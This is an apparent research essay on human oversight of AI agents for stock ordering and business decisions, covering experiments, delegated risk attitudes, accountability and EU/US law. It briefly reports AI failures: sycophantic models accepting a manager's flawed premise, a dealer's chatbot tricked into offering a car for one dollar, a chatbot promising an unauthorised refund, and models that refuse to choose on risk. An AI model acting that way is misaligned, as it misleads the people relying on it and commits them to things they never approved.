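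Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which a highly capable AI tool produced no measurable improvement when radiologists used it. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they didn't allow for how often they and the tool were looking at the same information.

Shared biases also appear in finance. In a talk summarized by Princeton (2026), Clifton Green reported that language models, like human investors, rely heavily on past returns when they rank stocks, and that changing the prompt reduced this only modestly. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while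 those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Because the study used only one stock, the accuracy results depend partly on what the price happened to do, and a sudden rise would have favoured the optimists. The shift towards optimism doesn't depend on how the price later moved.

But models and people don't always share a bias. In the newsvendor test in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, models ordered close to the optimum. A manager reviewing those orders might have lowered a good order of 225 to 200 because it looked too high.

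### A model, an ordering rule, or both

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested combinations of a model, a standard ordering rule and a person. Their first tests involved no people and used InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 ordering problems they built. They made up the demand for 720 problems, using ten patterns such as steady, rising and seasonal, and took the other 600 from sales of 200 H&M products. Orders arrive immediately in a third of the problems and after four periods in another third. In the rest, each order is equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never to arrive.

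The score compares profit with what a perfect buyer would earn by serving every customer and never holding leftover stock:

$$\text{score}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{profit}}{\text{margin per unit}\times\text{total demand}}\right)$$

The ordering rule estimates demand from the whole sales record, sets a target for stock, and orders the difference after counting what is already on the way, up to a cap. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, the average scores were:

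| Who places the order | Score |
|---|---|
| Rule | 0.445 |
| Model | 0.494 |
| Rule, using the model's forecasts | 0.501 |
| Model, after seeing the rule's advice | 0.538 |

The model's lead over the rule comes entirely from the problems with lost shipments. On those problems, the rule scored 0.154 because it kept counting lost goods as on the way and so ordered too little. The model scored 0.353 alone and 0.385 with the rule's advice. When deliveries were reliable, the rule did slightly better than the model (about 0.59 compared with 0.57). The best method in that case was to let the model forecast and the rule calculate the order, which scored 0.63. A rule that wrote off overdue orders might have closed much of the gap, but Baek and colleagues didn't test one.

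The rule also corrected the model's tendency to respond too little to costs. A buyer should hold more spare stock when running out is expensive compared with storage. As the optimal chance of covering demand rose from 50 to 95 per cent, the share of periods with stock left over rose only from 74 to 76 per cent for the model, compared with 47 to 60 per cent for the rule. GPT-4 had been similarly insensitive to costs in the newsvendor problem.

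The model sometimes treated noise as a trend. In one problem with steady demand of about 100, it treated a single period of 145 as a new, higher level and forecast 145 to 150 for the next. Demand in the next two periods was 115 and 89. But the model also had the information that swimwear sells in spring, which the rule could not get from five past sales figures.

The benefit depends on the model. On the H&M products, the rule alone scored about 0.40. With the rule's advice, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.47, Grok 4.1 Fast 0.43 and GPT-5 Mini only 0.41.

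### What people added in a classroom

Baek and colleagues then had 69 people manage three of the H&M products in a classroom game. Each participant used a different setup for each product, in random sequence. In one, they saw the rule's advice and placed the orders themselves. In another, they also saw the model's recommended order and its reasons. In the third, the model placed the orders, and participants could send it written guidance every four periods.

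| Who advises | Who places the order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Rule | 0.376 |
| Rule | Person | 0.466 |
| Rule | Model | 0.482 |
| Rule, plus a person's occasional guidance | Model | 0.464 |
| Rule and model | Person | 0.534 |

People with the final say did best, and their lead over each of the other methods is too large to be chance. Occasional guidance doesn't seem to have helped, since the model scored slightly higher without it, though the difference is within the margin of error. All the participants worked with the rule, so the experiment doesn't show how an unaided person would compare with the model.

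Human reviewers helped most clearly with a pair of trousers for which a quarter of orders never arrived. The model didn't always account for the losses and often followed the rule's recommended order, which treated the lost goods as stock on the way. In later periods, participants with the final say ordered well above the model's recommendation. Those who could only send guidance also saw the problem, and one wrote that "some orders may never arrive, make more generous orders". For a blazer, participants ordered less than the model suggested in summer and more towards autumn.

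Participants also tended to depart from the model's advice just after a jump in demand. Baek and colleagues interpret this as a response to information the model had missed. But this behavior looks the same as demand chasing, and it would have lost money if demand had been steady.

A higher average score doesn't prove that any person and model did better together than the better of the two would have done alone. Suppose the model scores 0.5 alone, half the people score 0.4 alone and the other half score 0.6. If the weaker half copy the model and the stronger half ignore it, the average is 0.55. This beats both the model and the average person, although each pair has only matched its better member.

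To rule this out, the researchers would need each person's score on the same product with and without the model, but people played each product only once. They therefore calculated a minimum from two groups. Let $a$ be the higher of a person's own score and the model's score, and let $b$ be the person's score with the model's advice. For any threshold $t$,

$$P(b>a)\ \ge\ P(a\le t)-P(b\le t)$$

Suppose 80 per cent of people have an $a$ of 0.5 or less, but only 30 per cent have a $b$, their score with the model's advice, of 0.5 or less. Then at least 50 per cent must have an $a$ of 0.5 or less and a $b$ above 0.5. Using the threshold where the gap between the two percentages was largest, the researchers estimated that at least 60 per cent of people gained from working with the model on the swimwear, 30 per cent on the blazer and 36 per cent on the trousers.

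Small samples make these minimums less certain. Each is the largest gap between two groups of about 21 people, and two such groups from the same population would typically differ by about 17 percentage points by chance. The swimwear result is well above that, but the blazer result could easily be chance. On average, people with the model's advice did slightly worse on the blazer than the better partner alone, and their average gain on the trousers was too small to distinguish from zero.

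### Why many teams do worse than the better partner

Most research on human-AI teams is less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, teams performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever partner, human or AI, was better alone.

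Human-AI teams beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One experiment included both cases. When classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

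The pattern continued with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 newer papers. Human-AI teams again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35.

The classroom experiment fits this pattern better than it first appears. With the rule's advice, the average person and the model were almost equally good, and each caught some things the other missed. The blazer was the product where the model did better than most participants, and the average gain disappeared there.

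Newer models will often outperform human reviewers on well-defined problems. In August 2026, programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best published methods on almost every problem in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, even when the model wrote the programs before seeing the specific cases. A manager who adjusts such a program's orders by intuition will probably make them worse.

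### Relying too much on advice

People can also fail as reviewers by accepting bad advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or handing it a decision when that is inappropriate. One of the measures in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) is the weight of advice, which can be written as

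$$w=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}$$

A buyer who planned to order 100 units, saw advice to order 200 and ordered 150 moved halfway toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. The buyer relied on the advice too little if 200 was the right order and too much if 100 was, so over-reliance can't be identified from the weight alone.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how much the level of risk in a model's advice affects people's choices. In 2024 they had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, then showed each employee one of two AI portfolios. GPT-4 Turbo had produced a risky portfolio and GPT-4o a cautious one from the same information. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two portfolios appeared in the employees' final choices. The advice changed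 how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on how much return they got for that risk. Adding a short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference. A firm that lets employees make the final decision may therefore still change its exposure to risk by changing the model that advises them.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When people had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they made fewer corrections and let more errors through. People sceptical of AI caught more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

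Business experience doesn't prevent over-reliance. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Using AI lowered the quality of their judgement by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities.

Conversation with a model may help people more than one-way advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a model. Accuracy rose by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and people improved even on questions the model couldn't answer alone. In separate experiments with one-way advice, people who received advice did worse than those who didn't on every question the AI got wrong. The tasks and AI systems also differed,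 so conversation may not explain the whole difference.

Conversation also carries a risk, because a model may agree with whatever the manager says. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) warns that a model that accepts a manager's flawed premise can make a poor decision worse. A manager who wants a second opinion should therefore ask for it before revealing a preferred answer.

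### Which supervision the evidence favours

For routine orders with known costs, the evidence favours letting a rule or a well-tested model decide, without a person approving each order. For products with unreliable deliveries or demand that depends on events outside the sales record, a person should make the final decision. Baek and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how often that person needs to step in. Participants who gave guidance every four periods scored lower, but this could be because they intervened less often or because they couldn't set the order themselves.

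A firm's best buyer isn't always the best person to review a model's orders. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with a model is partly separate from skill at working alone, with a correlation of at most 0.64 in their estimates. A firm can test how well candidates review by giving them a mix of good and bad orders.

The reviewer needs a calculated benchmark as well as the model's recommendation. A common remedy for over-reliance is to make people consider the evidence themselves before they accept advice. That won't help the newsvendor manager, whose own answer would be 177, but seeing that the formula gives 225 would help.

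A model's explanation is a poor substitute for such a benchmark. In Deb and Krishnan's *STOCKTAKE* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 ordered stock for an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks and wrote down what they thought was going wrong. They identified 84 to 88 per cent of hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier. Yet two of them, which identified problems slightly faster than the others, ended with higher costs than a simple rule that ignored every warning sign. A reviewer who read only their explanations would have approved many bad orders.

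Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten included conditions that told people the right answers. When people got the AI's explanations without this feedback, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, teams did better by 0.30, though this estimate is uncertain and the studies differed in other ways. Participants in the classroom game had both, since they could read the model's reasons and see each period's demand. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) similarly recommends showing people where the AI has succeeded and failed so far, by type of question.

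Choosing which cases to send to a reviewer matters because reviewers also change some correct decisions to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 2 per cent of orders wrong, a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of those errors but spoils 5 per cent of the good orders, and every bad order costs 100 dollars. Reviewing every order saves an average of 1.20 dollars per order through corrections and loses 4.90 dollars through new errors, before paying the reviewer. If the firm instead reviews only a group of orders with a 30 per cent error rate, it saves 18 dollars per reviewed order and loses 3.50.

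A firm can choose that group partly by warning signs that don't depend on anyone's intuition, such as an overdue delivery, a large gap between the model's order and the rule's, or a possible loss that the firm couldn't recover from. A model's own confidence is less reliable, as Jev's confident wrong answers to the adapted Linda question showed. Warning signs will also miss errors that look normal, like the order of 182 units. People may not notice a loss on their own either, as in Anthropic's *Project Deal*. A firm should therefore also compare a random sample of unflagged orders with calculated best orders, and repeat the check whenever it changes the model.

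## Whose judgement should count, and who answers for it

A reviewer can compare an order with the best order only after someone has decided what the firm wants. The newsvendor formula, for example, gives the order with the highest average profit, which is a better fit for an owner who can absorb a bad season than for one who can't. A belief task should go to the best forecaster, whether that is a person, a model or a formula. A preference task should go to someone with the right to set the preference, and being good at forecasting doesn't give anyone that right. Even if a model outperformed every human reviewer, someone would still have to tell it how much risk to take.

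Philosophers ask the same question about people who choose for others. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, gives a medical example. One treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, and the other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18. The second has the smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, but a reasonable patient could choose either. A shop faces a similar choice if it can pay 2,000 dollars to insure its stock against a 10 per cent chance of losing 18,000. Better forecasting won't settle whether an agent managing the shop's money should buy the policy.

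The agent could follow the owner's attitude to risk, maximize expected value, or lean towards caution. Thoma also considers letting the chooser apply any reasonable attitude, including their own. Doctors have some of this freedom, since they needn't order every test that an anxious patient wants. But a model's "own" attitude comes from its training and differs between developers, so an owner who gives no instructions about risk is in effect letting the developer decide. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that leading models are moving towards two extremes, with some refusing to choose and others rigidly risk-neutral.

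### The owner's attitude to risk

The best argument for following the owner's judgement is that the money is the owner's. An owner who wants to insure the stock has made a legitimate choice, and an agent that declines to buy the policy because it loses 200 dollars on average overrides that choice.

The strength of this argument depends on why the owner dislikes risk. Suppose the agent skips the policy, nothing goes wrong, and the shop ends the year 2,000 dollars better off. If the owner was cautious only to make sure of keeping enough money, the owner has lost nothing. If the owner minds being exposed to the risk, the agent did some harm even though nothing went wrong. Thoma finds the case for deferring to the owner strong in the second situation and doubtful in the first. An agent needn't copy every habit, such as always taking the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. A cautious owner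 may even want an agent that takes more risks.

The main objection is that an owner's attitude to risk can defeat the owner's aims. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate this with a broker's hypothetical figures for retirement savings. In these, 10,000 dollars invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about 390,000 in a conservative portfolio and 892,000 in an aggressive one, but the largest loss along the way was 14 per cent in the conservative portfolio and 44 per cent in the aggressive one. If a saver fears both a bad year and a poor retirement, the two fears favour different portfolios, so an adviser who wants to defer to the saver must still choose which fear to give more weight.

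In a company, it may also be unclear whose attitude to risk counts. A purchasing manager may avoid a good gamble because a visible failure would hurt their career, while shareholders with many other investments would gladly take it. The model's instructions on risk should come from whoever has authority over the money, who may not be the employee writing the prompt.

Clatterbuck and colleagues think close deference suits an agent that represents someone, for example by sending emails in their name. For an agent that is more like a tool, they suggest offering a menu of fixed risk levels with published track records, much as pension plans do. A travel agent's record might show how many flights its customers missed and how long they waited at airports. A stock-ordering agent's record might show how often stock ran out and how much was thrown away.

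### Expected value

Following each person's attitude to risk can harm the group they belong to. Suppose a company owns an umbrella shop and an ice-cream shop, and each manager prefers a sure profit of 50,000 dollars to an even chance of 110,000 or nothing. The umbrella shop's gamble pays off only in a wet summer and the ice-cream shop's only in a dry one. An agent that takes both gambles earns the company 110,000 dollars whatever the weather, while one that follows the managers' preferences earns 100,000. Thoma describes similar conflicts in public policy, where respecting everyone's attitude to risk can mean choosing an option that is certain to turn out worse. Maximising expected value avoids this problem, which is the best argument for doing so across a large firm.

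The objection to making an agent risk-neutral is that it imposes an attitude most people don't share. In the price-list experiments by Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, only 13 to 29 per cent of participants were risk-neutral, and most of the rest were risk-averse. An agent that always maximized expected value would almost never buy insurance, because insurers have to charge more than they expect to pay out. Many owners would consider that a serious fault, and their objection need not rest on a mistake about the odds.

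### Caution when others bear the loss

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that someone choosing on another person's behalf should follow that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her example of a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to drive without working belts, but not to fix them and arrive late. One reason is that someone who is worse off because of a gamble has a stronger complaint than someone who missed a gain. By this rule, an agent that can't ask the shop's owner should buy the insurance.

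Clatterbuck and colleagues object that a missed gain is also a loss. A client whose adviser was too cautious ends up with less money, just as a client whose investment failed does. Caution also costs more as it is repeated. An agent that buys 100 policies like the shop's gives up 20,000 dollars on average, and an owner could reasonably complain. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, goes further and argues that taking extra risk for someone else is sometimes permissible, and is easiest to justify when they have only bad options.

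A failing firm has only bad options, but its lenders pay for part of its gambles. Suppose a firm has 60,000 dollars, owes 100,000, and can take an even chance of ending up with 110,000 or nothing. Without the gamble, the lenders get 60,000 dollars and the owners get nothing. With it, the average results are:

| | No gamble | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Owners | 0 | 5,000 |
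| Total | 60,000 | 55,000 |

An agent that maximizes the owners' expected payoff takes the gamble, although it costs the lenders more than the owners gain. The case for extra caution is strongest here, because the people who bear most of the loss haven't agreed to the risk. The same applies to customers who might receive an unsafe product, and to the teachers in the pension-fund test. Owners have the right to set the level of risk only for their own money, so the agent also needs limits that protect other people.

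### Why a firm can't blame the model

When an AI agent makes a mistake, it can seem that nobody is responsible. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument for this view, which is that neither the developer nor the user controls what an autonomous system does in each case, and that blaming a machine makes no sense.

They favour a reply by Sven Nyholm, who compares the situation to a bank robbery in which an adult sends in a child with a gun. The child does most of the work, but the adult is accountable because the adult planned the robbery, supervises it and could step in. Accountability in this sense requires understanding why an act is right or wrong, and Clatterbuck and colleagues doubted in 2024 that language models did much more than cause outcomes. Later models may understand more, but they still have no money of their own to compensate a supplier.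 The firm chose the model, gave it authority to spend and keeps the profit.

Responsibility also depends on who is supposed to supervise. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two car crashes from 2016. It could make sense to hold a Tesla driver accountable if the driver was told to watch the road and take over when necessary. Google monitored its self-driving car itself, and accepted some responsibility when the car hit a bus. A firm that lets an agent order stock without supervision is closer to Google's position.

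In a similar case, Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that company policy didn't allow. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay, finding it "responsible for all the information on its website". But a firm isn't bound by everything its chatbot writes. When a user tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into offering a car for one dollar, the dealer didn't have to sell it. A firm can also pass some of the cost to its supplier by contract. Google, for instance, promised to cover certain copyright claims against customers of one of its AI tools.

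To find out who made a mistake, a firm needs a record from the time of the decision. For an important purchase, the record should include:

- the model version, its full instructions and the data it received
- the risk limit and the name of the person who set it
- the options, the possible losses and who would bear them
- the model's choice, with a calculated benchmark if one exists
- any change a reviewer made, with the reason

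The model's explanation can go in the record too, but it can't replace these items. The record also lets a reviewer judge the decision by what the firm knew at the time. If the uninsured shop burns down, that alone doesn't prove skipping the policy was wrong.

A good record also helps distinguish recklessness from negligence. A manager was reckless if they saw the agent ignore stock already on the way in tests and still used the agent without precautions, and negligent if they never ran such tests. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, an agent could tell the user how likely that result had been and ask whether to keep taking such risks. The answer would give the firm a more recent statement of the owner's preference.

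### When many firms use the same model

A firm can keep perfect records and still miss a danger that only appears across firms. Suppose $n$ retailers buy from one supplier, each retailer's order misses the best quantity by a typical amount $\sigma$ (the standard deviation), and any two retailers' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error in the supplier's total is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sigma\sqrt{n\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

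If 100 retailers each have a typical error of 10 units, their combined error is about 100 units when the errors are unrelated, because they mostly cancel out. A correlation of just 0.2 raises the combined error to 456 units, and identical errors raise it to 1,000. No retailer would notice the difference, since each is still off by about 10 units.

Firms that use the same model and react to the same news can make the same errors at the same time. In the typhoon experiment, a warning led most of the models to order more than the benchmark rule did. If hundreds of importers used one of those models, their extra orders could cause a shortage even if the port stayed open. In Wang's trading test, the agents sold heavily during the 2020 crash, and many such agents selling at once could push prices down further. In negotiations, a seller who finds a tactic that works on one buyer's agent can use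 it on every other agent that runs the same model.

The correlation will usually be well below 1, because firms give their agents different instructions and sales data. Random differences between runs also lower it, although they harm each firm separately. Human managers can make correlated errors too, since they read the same news and often copy competitors. But no single manager has as much influence as a developer, who can change the behaviour of thousands of firms' agents with one update. The developer and large suppliers are best placed to detect the problem because they can see many firms' orders.

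### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The strictest European rules on human oversight don't apply yet. Under the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance.

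The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set new starting dates for the Act's high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

INNOQ's *Annex III*, a summary of the uses covered by the strict rules, includes recruitment, promotion, dismissal, the allocation of tasks to staff, and credit scoring, but not stock ordering or price negotiation. A purchasing agent could still come under those rules if the firm also had it decide which customers may pay in instalments, since that can involve judging a person's creditworthiness.

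Some lighter duties already apply to ordinary business agents. Under the July regulation, firms that use AI must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of it. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They generally require AI systems that interact with people to disclose that they are AI, which matters for an agent that bargains with customers.

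EU data-protection law covers decisions about people, whatever technology a firm uses. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, generally bars decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This can include an automatic refusal of credit, but not an order for 200 chairs. There are exceptions when a contract requires the decision, the law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Having a person sign off at the end may therefore not exempt a firm from the rule.

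In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It is not binding, and Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes a regulator as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a bank's language-model agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported that the regulators planned to request information on those systems.

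Ordinary stock ordering and price negotiation therefore mostly fall outside the strictest duties. General contract and consumer law still applies, as Air Canada found.

### The case against a reviewer for every decision

Human review can cost more than it saves. Suppose an agent places 10,000 orders a month and a reviewer spends three minutes on each. That takes 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time employees. At $30 an hour, each review costs $1.50, more than the $1.20 per order that corrections saved in the earlier example. Reviewers also share some of the model's biases and make some good orders worse.

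Hiring a single reviewer to save money could make matters worse. That person would have less than a minute per order and would probably approve most of them without reading them. If an order turned out to be an expensive mistake, the firm would find the reviewer's name on it, but not that of the manager who chose the model and set the workload. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert says too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

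Ben Green made this criticism in more detail in 2022, after surveying 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't do the job these policies give them, so the policies create false confidence and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The AI Act's article on oversight requires less, since a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still approve a bad order.

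Green wrote about governments, whose decisions can affect people's freedom or benefits, so the argument doesn't fully apply to a firm buying chairs. But a firm can apply the same test before it relies on a reviewer. If the reviewer can't catch planted errors in the time available, the firm should change the reviewer's job or drop it, and hold the executive who approved the agent responsible for its orders.

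An owner shouldn't leave the preference to the model just because reviewing every order costs too much. The owner can decide once how much cash the firm must keep and which losses it may not impose on others, and software can apply those limits to all 10,000 orders. The owner needs to reconsider them only when the firm's finances, the agent's authority or the people exposed to its mistakes change.
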